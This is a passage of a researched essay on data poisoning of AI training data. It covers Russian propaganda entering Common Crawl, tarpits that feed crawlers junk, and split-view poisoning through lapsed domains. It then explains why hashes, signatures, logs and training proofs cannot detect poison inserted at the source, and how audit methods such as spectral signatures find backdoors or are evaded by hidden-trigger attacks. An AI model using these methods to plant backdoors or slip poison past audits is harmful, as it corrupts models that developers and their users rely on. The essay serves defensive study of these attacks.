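A data void doesn't rule out manipulation either, since a propagandist can look for subjects that nobody else covers and write about them. Riddle, a publication about Russian politics, similarly argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation of chatbots that cite Russian state media, refers to earlier research suggesting that hostile states target these voids.

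Neither study isolates the effect of training. All the chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested could search the web without being told to. A cleaner experiment would switch search off and put the same questions to two similar models, one trained before the network began publishing and one trained after.

### Propaganda in the crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), bears more directly on training. DFRLab searched Common Crawl for pages from the network's English-language site and found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a list of its pages, which makes them easy to copy. DFRLab's earlier *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia, which could provide another way into training data.

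Forty thousand pages is a tiny share of an archive that gains about two billion a month, but DFRLab expects them to skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, especially in languages with less training text. It could not test this because the model it chose, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base, was trained on data up to December 2023, before most of the network's articles existed. DFRLab needed a large model without chatbot training because that training tends to hide memorised text.

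DFRLab could test older propaganda by giving the model the opening sentence of a known article and letting it continue. With a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model produced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times during 2023.

This is good evidence that state propaganda has entered a released model, but it doesn't show a successful attack. A model that can finish an article from its first sentence won't necessarily repeat the article's claims when someone asks about laboratories in Ukraine, and DFRLab did not report testing this. RT also publishes for human readers, so the article could have entered the training data without anyone trying to poison a model.

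The same test failed on Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, Doppelgänger. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages in 2023, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

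Some propaganda stayed out of Common Crawl only because of how its websites were built. Glassbridge, a network of sites run by Chinese public-relations firms, loads its articles with code that runs in the visitor's browser. Common Crawl doesn't run such code, so it saved the pages without the articles. Press releases on the same sites load without that code, so Common Crawl could save them. The model could recite one of these releases, about a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary on the Iraq War, but it may have learned the text from another copy, because the broadcaster also distributed it through PR Newswire, a commercial service.

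### What a failed search can rule out

Poisoning attacks may have happened without anyone finding them. When Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already poisoned image datasets through lapsed domains, their only suspect was the squatter in CC-3M who replaced pictures with advertisements. That result is fairly solid for domains with more than ten images, because the researchers had the original pictures. Comparing exact files flagged two more domains, but their registrations had lapsed without a change of owner, and the owners had re-encoded the images.

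The result for LAION-400M is weaker because the researchers had no original images, only numerical summaries from CLIP, a model that gives similar pictures similar numbers. They would have missed any picture that an attacker had altered while keeping its summary nearly the same.

They also inspected only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains on which an image had changed. Suppose that a share q of those domains were malicious and that the researchers checked n of them at random. The chance of finding none would be:

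(1 − q)ⁿ

The chance of seeing no malicious domains is 5% when q ≈ 3/n. If n was 3,000, the researchers could have missed a q of 0.1%, or about 4,200 malicious domains, with that probability. Their sample was not fully random. It included the 700 domains with the most changed images, so they would have been more likely to spot a very large attack.

An attacker needs much less than that. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, which made a newly trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The search makes a large, careless attack before August 2022 unlikely, but an attack of this size could have gone unnoticed, as could one that began and ended between the researchers' two downloads in April and August 2022.

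Similar doubts apply to the lack of any publicly known case in a production model. A model may already contain a backdoor whose trigger nobody has used, and a company that found one might prefer not to announce it.

### Why people do it, and the case against

People who poison data deliberately have different aims. In Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, Iocaine's developer says he mainly wants to help rights holders keep crawlers away from their work and to curb crawlers that ignore robots.txt, the file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid. 404 Media reported that Nepenthes' creator suggests using it defensively, to hide a site's real pages among fake ones, or offensively, to waste AI companies' resources.

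The people behind Poison Fountain have a larger target. According to Futurism, their website describes machine intelligence as "a threat to the human species" and states that they intend to damage it. An insider called the project a weapon, arguing that regulation cannot stop a technology that has already spread around the world. The Pravda network's supporters want influence. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told Russian officials that by spreading their narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI", according to NewsGuard.

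Artists have a more personal grievance, since companies train on their work without asking. Thomson, who researches visual communication, suggests seeing data poisoning as a response to an intrusion on artists' moral rights. An essay republished by Stuff (2026) compares it to civil disobedience and to older sabotage by workers, such as hotel staff who put salt in the sugar bowls.

In *AI poisoning*, a Polish essay on these methods, Wilkowski (2026) accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems but doubts that this counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. One difficulty is that poison published in 2026 can't affect the copies of the web that companies saved in earlier years, so established developers can fall back on those copies while newcomers can't.

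Tarpits don't reliably catch only badly behaved crawlers. The robots.txt file on the public Nepenthes site excludes only the download folders, so a crawler that obeys it can still enter the tarpit. Poison Fountain returns generated text even when a crawler requests robots.txt. Common Crawl, which saved pages from both, supplies academics and small open projects as well as large companies. DFRLab expects smaller developers to be more exposed than the leading laboratories because they rely more on public crawls and are less likely to filter them rigorously.

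Poisoning could also harm people who have no part in the dispute. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that specialised systems in hospitals and banks often learn from narrower datasets with fewer security checks. A protester who aims faulty code at one company's chatbot cannot keep it out of a bank's software.

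## What do hashes, signatures and training proofs establish?

The page of tarpit text in FineWeb would pass any check for tampering, because the saved copy is exactly what the website sent. Developers have good tools for proving that nobody has altered a dataset since a given time, or even that a model was trained only on that dataset. None of these proofs covers what happened at the source before collection.

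### A hash of one file

Most of the proposals below use SHA-256, a hash function that produces 256-bit fingerprints, usually written as 64 characters. Since any change to a file changes its fingerprint, a matching hash proves that the file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier.

What a check can detect depends on when that person took the earlier hash. A comparison reveals an attack only if:

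t(hash) < t(attack) < t(check)

Suppose the crawler hashes the encyclopedia article when it saves it at 14:05. The hash will reveal any change made to the saved copy at 15:00. It can't reveal the edit at 14:02, because the false claim about the medicine was already in the file when the crawler hashed it. Later checks will show only that the saved copy, including the false claim, hasn't changed since 14:05.

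Hashes work best against changes to stored data. Zahálka (2023), in *Trainwreck*, studies an intruder who replaces a company's training pictures with near-identical copies. No pixel value changes by more than about 3% of its range, so a person would struggle to spot the difference. But when Zahálka altered every training picture in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, one classifier's accuracy on unaltered test pictures fell from 88% to 12%. Comparing hashes would reveal the swap at once. Zahálka calls this a reliable defence, provided that the company has a "guaranteed-clean canonical copy" to compare with. No such copy exists for a web crawl, though a company that took its own photographs may well have one.

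Zahálka also warns against MD5, an older hash function for which researchers can construct two different files with the same hash. This weakness especially helps an attacker who controls the source from the start, who could serve a harmless picture while the dataset's maintainer records the hash, then swap in a poisoned one with the same hash. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, observed that training data rarely came with anything stronger than an MD5 hash on a website.

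### When an attacker and an honest author write the same bytes

Suppose two people type the same false sentence about the medicine. One has misread a leaflet and the other wants to mislead. Let x be the resulting file and T any test that receives only the bytes of the file. Then:

T(x, written by the attacker) = T(x, written by the honest author)

This holds because the attacker and the honest author produced the same x. No test of x, however sophisticated, can return "attack" for one and "mistake" for the other.

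For a hash taken at collection, the result is starker. Let A mean that an attacker shaped the content and M that the file matches its hash. If nobody has altered the file since collection, it will match in either case:

P(M | A) = P(M | not A) = 1, and so P(A | M) = P(A)

A developer who thought there was a 1% chance that an attacker had shaped the article should still think so after a million successful checks.

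The argument is about who wrote the content, so it doesn't rule out tests that judge the content itself. A pharmacist could recognise the claim as false from the words alone, and a developer might want to delete it whoever wrote it. Some poison consists of text that hardly any honest person would write, such as the strings of random tokens in Souly and colleagues' gibberish documents. But a hash is useless for such judgements, because the hash of a true sentence looks as random as the hash of a false one.

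*Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) gives a scenario in which a company deliberately certifies poisoned data. The company wants to share its dash-cam footage with researchers but stop unlicensed users from training on it. It alters every frame slightly so that a standard model can't learn from the footage, and gives licensed users a way to remove the changes. It publishes the altered footage with a SHA-256 hash so that anyone can verify its integrity. An unlicensed user who checks the hash will correctly conclude that the files are the ones the company published, but a model trained on them will still be useless.

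### Hashing the images in a list

A hash can stop split-view poisoning because it lets a user check downloaded bytes against a fingerprint taken before the attack. The maintainer downloads the picture x from a listed address and publishes h = H(x) beside the caption. Later, a user downloads x′ from the same address and keeps it only if H(x′) = h. Someone who has since bought the domain would need a different picture with the same SHA-256 hash, and nobody knows how to make one. Carlini and colleagues describe the protection against this attack as perfect.

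Few people had this protection when the researchers began their study. Of the ten datasets they examined, only two small collections of faces, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes, and for each of these only one of the six most popular download scripts checked the hashes. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including CC-3M and LAION-400M, began publishing SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added hash checking to img2dataset, the tool behind 75% of the requests to the domains they had bought, but users still have to switch it on.

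The timing rule also applies to the backup hashes that the researchers supplied for datasets where they had the original images or something close to them. If an attacker had replaced a picture after the maintainer wrote its caption but before anyone hashed it, the published hash would match the attacker's picture.

Strict checking also discards usable images. Carlini and colleagues compared the CC-3M images from the first download in 2018 with a new download in 2023.

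| CC-3M images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Online and matching the original hash | 1.1 million |
| Online but changed | 1.8 million |

A user who required matching hashes would discard 62% of the pictures that still download and keep only a third of the original dataset. Website owners change pictures for many harmless reasons, such as recompressing them or uploading a sharper version. By a low estimate, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of about 2,600 pictures in 2022. Some developers may decide that keeping out that many pictures isn't worth losing 1.8 million.

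Many of the 1.8 million pictures would pass a check that used a perceptual hash instead, because it gives similar fingerprints to pictures that look alike. Carlini and colleagues reject this option because an attacker could adjust a poisoned picture until its fingerprint matched the original's. Finding a second file that matches a cryptographic hash is infeasible, but many files match a perceptual hash by design, and the attacker needs only one of them to be harmful. Some attacks might not need any adjustment; Zahálka's pictures differ so little from the originals that they would probably pass a perceptual check designed to ignore compression.

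Text has the same problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that a slight change in wording produces an unrelated hash even if the meaning stays the same. A developer could use a list of hashes to delete exact copies of a known poisoned document, but the list would miss reworded copies.

### A Merkle tree over a dataset

A Merkle tree, or hash tree, combines the hashes of many items into a single hash, which makes it practical to pin down the exact contents of a dataset with billions of items. For a dataset of four pages, someone hashes each page, then hashes the results in pairs, and finally hashes the two results together to get the root. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones. The last column shows what happens if someone alters page 3.

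| Hash | Computed from | Original | After a change to page 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Page 1 | 4f | 4f |
| h₂ | Page 2 | 91 | 91 |
| h₃ | Page 3 | c7 | **2b** |
| h₄ | Page 4 | 08 | 08 |
| h₁₂ | h₁ and h₂ | d3 | d3 |
| h₃₄ | h₃ and h₄ | 6a | **e5** |
| Root | h₁₂ and h₃₄ | 1c | **70** |

The change to page 3 alters every hash on the path up to the root, so anyone who knows the root should be 1c will notice.

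The tree also allows a short proof that a particular page belongs to the dataset. For page 3, the dataset's owner hands over the page with h₄ (08) and h₁₂ (d3). The checker hashes the page to get c7, combines it with 08 to get 6a, and combines d3 with 6a to get 1c. Pages 1, 2 and 4 can stay secret. Each doubling of the dataset adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a dataset of a billion pages needs about 30 hashes.

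A hash tree can cover labels as well as files. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), on attacks against models trained on sound recordings, proposes hashing each recording's identifier, label, audio and computed features together. Changing one label then changes the root, and the training program does not start. This detects labels changed after the owner built the tree, but not labels that were already wrong, because the root was computed from them.

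A Merkle root proves which items belong to a dataset, but not that anyone trained on them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses Merkle trees to record what data are worth, explicitly claims only that its records are intact, not that the training calculation was correct.

If page 3 is the encyclopedia article from 14:05, it contained the false claim about the medicine from the beginning. The root 1c then commits the owner to a poisoned dataset, and the short proof establishes that the dataset includes the poisoned page.

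### Signatures

To create a digital signature, the publisher uses a secret key to sign the file's hash or the dataset's root. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If it is valid, it proves that somebody with access to the secret key approved exactly these bytes.

Stokes and colleagues build a system called VAMP around this idea. A dataset's publisher creates a signed manifest, a record that contains the data's hashes and can point back to the earlier datasets used to make it. Similar manifests cover the training software and the finished model. The data attacks that VAMP addresses are changes made by insiders or by someone who intercepts the dataset in transit, and signed hashes work well against both.

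The paper claims more than this, however. It states that once hashes have authenticated the data, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured", and that authentication "ensures the veracity of the final results". Its more careful conclusion claims only to mitigate "one class of data poisoning attacks". The broader statements would be reasonable if "integrity" meant only that nobody had changed anything, but an honest publisher can sign a dataset without knowing that a stranger poisoned one of its sources. Berghoff correctly writes that his own hash-based scheme "does not make any statement about the integrity of the data themselves".

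*Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) still makes the stronger claim, arguing that signed provenance extends integrity guarantees to "the semantic origins of model behavior". Such records can identify the files a model learned from, but whoever wrote the files decides what they mean, and with a hostile source that may be the attacker.

*TAIBOM* (2025) makes a more practical case for signed records of datasets. It notes that SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for listing software components, can store hashes but provide no systematic way to track versions of a dataset. Version records won't identify a poisoned file, but once someone finds one, the records can help the developer work out when it entered the dataset and which models it may have affected.

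### Public logs

An append-only log is a public list that its operator can add to, but nobody can change or remove an entry without others noticing. It proves that an entry existed by a certain time and that everyone who consults the log sees the same entry. Browsers rely on such logs, in a system called Certificate Transparency, to catch organisations that issue false certificates for websites.

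Carlini and colleagues suggest that dataset maintainers should log every address with its caption and hash. Intruders who took over a maintainer's systems would then leave evidence if they sent a doctored list to one laboratory and the true list to everyone else. Outsiders could also find wrong captions and expired domains over time. Stokes and colleagues add that a log establishes the order in which people published things. A signature alone can't, because its date comes from the signer's own clock, which a dishonest signer can set to any date.

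The date in a log is only the latest date the file could have been created. If the crawler's operator logs the article's hash at 15:00, everyone can be sure that the copy existed by then, but the log doesn't show whether the false claim had been in the article for three minutes or three years.

### Certificates from the source

None of the tools so far can catch a lying collector, because someone who makes up a web page can still hash it, sign it and log it. Catching the lie requires evidence that the page came from the website. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that provides this evidence, known as an oracle. A computer protected against tampering, even by its owner, fetches the page and issues a certificate that the website sent these exact bytes. In the notation used earlier, the certificate proves that D = C(W(t)), so an outsider can check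 that collection was faithful.

In the survey's example, an oracle can prove that a weather report came from the chosen site, but not that it rained. Allen and colleagues add that a trustworthy source is often a strong sign of trustworthy data. That is fair for a weather service that writes its own reports, but less convincing for an encyclopedia that strangers can edit or an old domain with a new owner. An oracle that fetched the article at 14:05 would correctly certify that the encyclopedia had sent the false claim.

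C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, moves the signature back to the person or device that made a picture or recording. As Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026) explain in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, the file carries a signed manifest that lists its origin and edits. A checker confirms that the hash in the manifest matches the file and that the signer's certificate traces back to a trusted authority. Passing both checks proves that this signer attached this history to this file.

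Taking a screenshot of a picture breaks the link, and so does uploading the picture to a social network that compresses it again. Such changes probably account for many of the failed matches in CC-3M, so a missing manifest is weak evidence of an attack. The same paper also considers insiders who get hold of a signing key for less than $50,000. An attacker may not need to steal a key, because a poisoner could photograph a staged scene with a genuine camera and get valid credentials, much as someone could heat a temperature sensor and get an accurate log of misleading temperatures.

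### Proving what a model learned from

A developer who has published the root of one dataset could secretly train on another. Training proofs are meant to rule this out by showing that a given model came from running a given training program on the dataset with the published root.

The simplest proof is to train the model again. In Berghoff's scheme, the developer builds a hash tree over the model's starting parameters, the training method, the hashes of the data and the order in which the program used the data. If nothing else affects the outcome, a checker who repeats the training must get the same model. Repeating it takes as much computation as the original training.

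Berghoff therefore also describes a cheaper version, in which the developer saves the model at intervals and the checker repeats only a random selection of the stretches between them. If there are m stretches and the checker repeats v of them, each one escapes with probability 1 − v/m. A developer who has faked a of them will go unnoticed with a probability of roughly:

P(unnoticed) ≈ (1 − v/m)^a

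In Berghoff's example, training is divided into 2,500 stretches, and the developer has faked five of them. A checker who repeats 50 stretches misses all five fakes 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the checker would have to repeat about 45% of the training. A dishonest developer could also put a large amount of poison into one stretch and lie about how many training steps it contained.

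A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a calculation was correct, which a checker can verify quickly without repeating the calculation or seeing the private data behind it. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) report a fine-tuning system whose proof takes up 4 to 6 megabytes and can be verified in less than 0.2 seconds. But each training step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, so proving 1,000 steps one after another would take between about five and nine hours. The system also covers only fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters. Allen and colleagues consider full training much harder to prove than the use of a finished model, because training runs for a long time and each step depends on the ones before it.

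In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) made such checks practical for larger models by accepting a small chance that cheating goes undetected. Their software writes a signed record of each update to the model, containing a hash of the data used and compact fingerprints of the model before and after. It also replays a random selection of updates. They designed the fingerprints so that a false update either shows up in them or changes many parameters, which makes a replay more likely to catch it. On a model with about 2 billion parameters, the largest they tested, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

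The guarantee depends on the part of the software that signs the records. The formal argument assumes that this part runs in a cryptographically secure way. The fast version instead runs it as a scrambled program on the developer's machine and assumes that the developer can't imitate or modify it. That assumption is less reliable than the assumption that a hash is hard to forge, particularly when the developer has a lot of money and a reason to cheat.

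With a certificate of this kind, an investigator could still check whether a particular model trained on a particular article from the Pravda network, which DFRLab could not do. Liu and Sharma support queries about whether a document was in the training data or absent from it. The certificate guards against undeclared data if the developer publishes the model, and also against false claims to have left something out if the developer publishes the data too. Since the queries rely on hashes, they would probably miss a rewritten version of the article.

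No training proof helps a developer who doesn't know which documents are poisoned. If the developer honestly declares a dataset containing 250 backdoor documents and trains on exactly that dataset, they will receive a valid certificate for a model with a backdoor.

### Proving that a secret model passed a test

Developers could use similar proofs to show that a model has a desirable property while keeping the model and its data secret. Allen and colleagues describe one such system, ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to the model and data. An outside auditor can later choose a test and receive a proof that the developer ran it correctly. Outsiders could therefore search a secret dataset for poison, although the result would be only as good as the search method.

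*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) shows that a dishonest developer who knows the test questions in advance can forge training data to suit them. The remedy is to make the developer commit to the data or the model before seeing the test. Of the nine earlier protocols with formal security guarantees that the paper examined, most either assumed that the training data or the model was trustworthy or did not specify when the developer would see the questions.

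Even the sound protocols certify only how a model behaves on the questions in the test. If none of those questions contains a backdoor's trigger, the developer can obtain an accurate certificate of good behaviour for a model that has the backdoor.

### Which attacks each tool can detect

The table below assumes that someone took each hash when the maintainer or crawler first saw the content and stored it where an intruder can't replace it. The signature and the log apply to those hashes. The C2PA column assumes that the developer knows which files should have credentials. A lasting comment is one that stays on an unmoderated page for years. In the last three rows, the attack comes before the first hash and the source itself sends the poisoned content, so every check succeeds.

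| Attack | Hash or Merkle root | Signature | Public log | Oracle | C2PA | Training proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered storage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Signed files only | Yes |
| Lying collector | No | No | Only if users receive different versions | Yes | Only changes to signed files | Only lies about what the model learned from |
| Split-view poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the original was signed | No |
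| Frontrunning poisoning | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Lasting comment | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Hostile environment | No | No | No | No | No | No |

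## Can an audit of the finished dataset find the poison?

An audit can find poison that a hash can't, because an auditor expects clean data to look a certain way. The auditor can check whether a text is gibberish, whether a picture of a plane is labeled "bird", or whether the same odd phrase appears in 250 unrelated documents. Each check relies on a guess about how poison differs from ordinary data, and misses the poison if the guess is wrong.

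### What auditors look for

The simplest audits apply fixed rules or a quality classifier to one document at a time. Developers already do this during curation, mostly to remove junk, so a well-formed document can pass even if its content is wrong. Most of Poison Fountain's faulty code got through one curation pipeline because nothing in it checked whether the code worked.

Rule-based filters work well against crude attacks. *Phantom Transfer* tested one that flags examples containing words that are unusually common in the suspect dataset compared with a reference dataset. It caught every poisoned example in a dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick", with no false alarms. A language model that checked for suspicious themes also caught them all, but it flagged 6% of the examples without the trigger because they were objectionable for other reasons. On a subtler dataset about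 Israeli dishes, the word filter caught none of the poisoned examples, even with a clean version of the data for comparison. The language model caught them all, but only after the researchers had told it how the attack worked.

Outlier tests look for a small group of examples that differs from the rest. Influence methods estimate how a model would behave if it had trained without a particular example. An investigator can also use these estimates for traceback, which starts from a bad output and searches for the training examples most responsible for it. Traceback from a backdoor is possible only after someone has seen the trigger work.

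### Spectral signatures, step by step

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) developed an outlier test that researchers still adapt to new kinds of data, including computer code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). Their experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures for each of ten labels. In one attack, they added 500 pictures of planes with a single altered pixel and labelled them "bird". The trained network then classified about 90% of planes with that pixel as birds, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at about 92%.

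To find the poison, the auditor first trains a network on the whole dataset, poison included. Before it produces a label, the network turns each picture into lists of numbers called representations. For each label, the auditor takes the representation R(xᵢ) of every picture, subtracts the average R̄, and finds the direction v in which the results vary most. Each picture's outlier score measures how far it lies from the average in that direction:

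scoreᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

The auditor then removes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest. The procedure needs an upper limit on the number of poisoned pictures, and it removes one and a half times that number from each label.

Here is an invented example with ten pictures under one label and only two numbers in each representation.

| Pictures | Representation | After subtracting the average, (2, 0) | Score |
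|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (−1, 0) | (−3, 0) | 9 |
| 2 clean | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| 2 clean | (0, −1) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| 2 clean | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 poisoned | (10, 0) | (8, 0) | **64** |

The poisoned pictures stretch the data horizontally, so v is the horizontal direction. If the auditor allows for two poisoned pictures, the procedure removes three: the two poisoned ones and one of the clean ones with a score of 9.

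The method needs the network's representations because the poison is too faint in the pictures themselves. When Tran and colleagues ran the same calculation on raw pixels, it failed. But during training, the network learns to represent the altered pixel strongly, because it is a very good clue that a plane should get the label "bird". This strong representation makes the attack work and also allows the test to find the poison.

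With 500 poisoned planes, the procedure removed all but seven, and the retrained network classified 1.5% of the altered planes as birds, close to the 1.2% for a network trained without poison. With 250, it missed 57, but the rate fell from 74% to 2%. It removed all or nearly all the poison in most of the paper's other attacks.

### When poison doesn't stand out

Spectral signatures depend on the assumption that poisoned examples differ from clean ones, in the network's representations, by much more than clean examples differ from each other. Tran and colleagues prove that the test can separate the two groups if:

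‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

The two μs are the groups' average representations, σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. The researchers tried to challenge the assumption by merging cats and dogs into one label, "pets", so that the clean pictures would vary more. The test still removed nearly all the poison.

A constant number of poisoned documents becomes harder to detect as the clean data grow, because ε shrinks and the condition then requires a larger gap between the averages. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the averages must be about 11σ apart to meet the condition. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, they must be about 4,900σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the test might work with a smaller gap. An auditor could also raise ε by splitting the data into smaller groups, but ordinary web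 text has no labels like "bird" to split it by.

An attacker can also avoid creating the separation. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes poisoned pictures that have correct labels and no visible trigger. The researchers ran the spectral test on 800 clean pictures and 100 poisoned ones, specified which label to examine, and let it flag 135 pictures. For most pairs of labels they tried, it flagged none of the poisoned pictures, and at best it flagged about half. The representations of the clean and poisoned pictures hardly differed.

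### Is it a backdoor or a hat?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no test can work against every attack without assumptions about the data or the attack. In their main example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. The hats acted as a backdoor, because a model trained on the altered dataset tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. Yet every picture labelled "cat" does contain a cat, and some people do put hats on their cats.

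A pattern that nobody planted can also act like a backdoor trigger. Pasting a tennis ball onto a photograph can make an ImageNet model label the whole picture "tennis ball", and adding antlers can make a CIFAR-10 model label an image "deer". An attacker could exploit either pattern as if it had been planted. So an auditor who has only the dataset can find patterns that strongly affect a model, but can't tell from the data which ones somebody planted. This extends the problem of identical bytes from single files to patterns across a whole dataset.

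Khaddaj and colleagues looked for the assumptions in earlier defences and found a way around each one. Outlier tests fail if an attacker keeps the representations of poisoned examples close to those of clean ones. Some tests assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones, but a correctly labelled photo of a cat in a hat may well help. Another group of defences guarantees that no attack below a certain size can succeed, provided that common features are enough to classify well. Real datasets contain many rare features that matter, so these defences either guarantee protection against only small amounts of poison or greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

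Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. A feature here is anything a picture either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be a model's average score on pictures with the feature when exactly k other pictures with that feature were in its training data. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Suppose p training pictures contain the trigger. The assumption is that, for some fraction α between 0 and 1 and some margin δ above zero, the trigger is stronger than every other feature φ that also occurs in p pictures:

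s_trigger(αp) ≥ s_φ(αp) + δ

This assumption is appealing because an attacker can't easily break it without weakening the attack. The value of g is low with no poison, because the model doesn't yet respond to the trigger, and high with all p poisoned pictures, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. If g rises more steeply for another feature, that feature would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason why a defence should remove the attacker's and leave the other. A developer might disagree, because one of the paper's examples of a strong feature is a rare dog breed, and most developers would want to keep a rare breed, or a rare language, in the data.

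### What the stronger test costs

Khaddaj and colleagues measured strength without knowing the trigger by training 100,000 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimating how much each training picture raises or lowers the score on every other picture. Poisoned pictures raise one another's scores, because a model that has seen many red squares labelled "airplane" becomes more confident about the next one. The researchers searched for groups of pictures that strongly raised one another's scores, removed the 10% of pictures that appeared in such groups most often (20% in one experiment with more poison), and trained a new model on the rest.

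They compared the method with spectral signatures on eight attacks. In three of the four attacks with false labels, a model trained after spectral filtering classified no more than 31% of triggered pictures correctly, compared with about 85% of ordinary ones. With the new method, the figure for triggered pictures was at least 83% in all eight attacks. The amount of poison may partly explain the gap. In two of the three failures, 2,500 pictures were poisoned, or 5% of the dataset. If they all had the same label, they would have made up about a third of the pictures under it, too many to count as outliers.

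The amount of poison also caused problems for the new method. In one experiment, a random half of the dataset contained so many poisoned pictures that adding another had no effect, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. In a check that used the true list of poisoned pictures, a poisoned picture had only a 61% chance of ranking above a clean one. Training the models on 30% of the data instead of half raised this to 99%. An auditor without the true list might not know that the sample size was wrong.

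Training 100,000 models is feasible on a dataset of tiny images, but not when each one is a large language model. An auditor of web text would need a way to estimate influence with much less compute, and that estimate may be less accurate.

### A proof that effective poison is detectable

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion to Khaddaj and colleagues. It claims to prove that any effective poisoning attack is detectable, whatever method the attacker used.

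Their test compares a dataset D with a possibly poisoned version of it, P. For an input x and a possible label y, the p-value p(x, y) is roughly the share of examples that fit the dataset at least as badly as x would with that label. A low p-value means that the label would be surprising. In practice, the researchers trained one model on each dataset and calculated the p-values from the models' outputs. The test then looks for a label that is plausible under both datasets:

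overlap(x) = the largest value, over all labels y, of min(p_D(x, y), p_P(x, y))

The test flags x if the overlap is at or below a chosen threshold ε. Suppose an attacker has taught a model to call any jet with a small magenta square an airliner. The p-values in this table are invented.

| Label for a military jet with the square | p-value under D | p-value under P | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
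| Military jet | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Airliner | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Bird | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The overlap is 0.03, so with a threshold of 0.05 the test flags the picture.

The theorem requires D to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering its examples would not change their joint probability, and P to be an effectively poisoned version of D. The two datasets are then "conformally separable", meaning that their probability of sharing a plausible label is below (1 − ε)². Two independent clean datasets would share one with a probability of at least (1 − ε)², or about 90% when ε is 0.05.

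Much of this result follows from the definition of an effective attack. An attack is effective only if the attacker's label is implausible under D and is the only plausible label under P, so the two sets of plausible labels can't overlap. The theorem also shows that this lack of overlap would be unusual if both datasets were clean and independent.

The result is compatible with Khaddaj and colleagues' argument because the clean dataset supplies the missing assumption. In the hat example, a model trained on the original ImageNet doesn't treat a hat as evidence of a cat, so comparing the two models could expose the attack. The tennis ball would affect both models equally, so the test would correctly not flag it as an added backdoor.

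A developer who collects from hostile sources usually has no clean version of the dataset to compare it with. Esfandiari and colleagues present their test as protection for a dataset that was clean at some point, and they don't know how much clean data it needs. A small trusted collection might be enough for some attacks, but they haven't shown this for web text. The theorem also applies only to data with a finite set of labels, and its definition covers attackers who alter existing examples but not those who add new ones.

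The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500 poisoned and 500 clean pictures held out of training. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded almost every time. The test missed 2.4% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the clean ones. At a nominal poison rate of 0.002%, the attack still succeeded 69% of the time, but the test missed 48% of the poisoned pictures. The researchers poisoned a new random sample in each pass through the data, so training included more distinct poisoned pictures than these rates suggest.

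They also tested Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters some training pictures so that a model misclassifies one chosen picture, which the attacker never touches. Their test missed 9% of these attacks and had a false-alarm rate of 3%. That is a good result against a subtle attack, but the same false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 30 million documents in a clean dataset of a billion.

### Finding 250 documents in a billion

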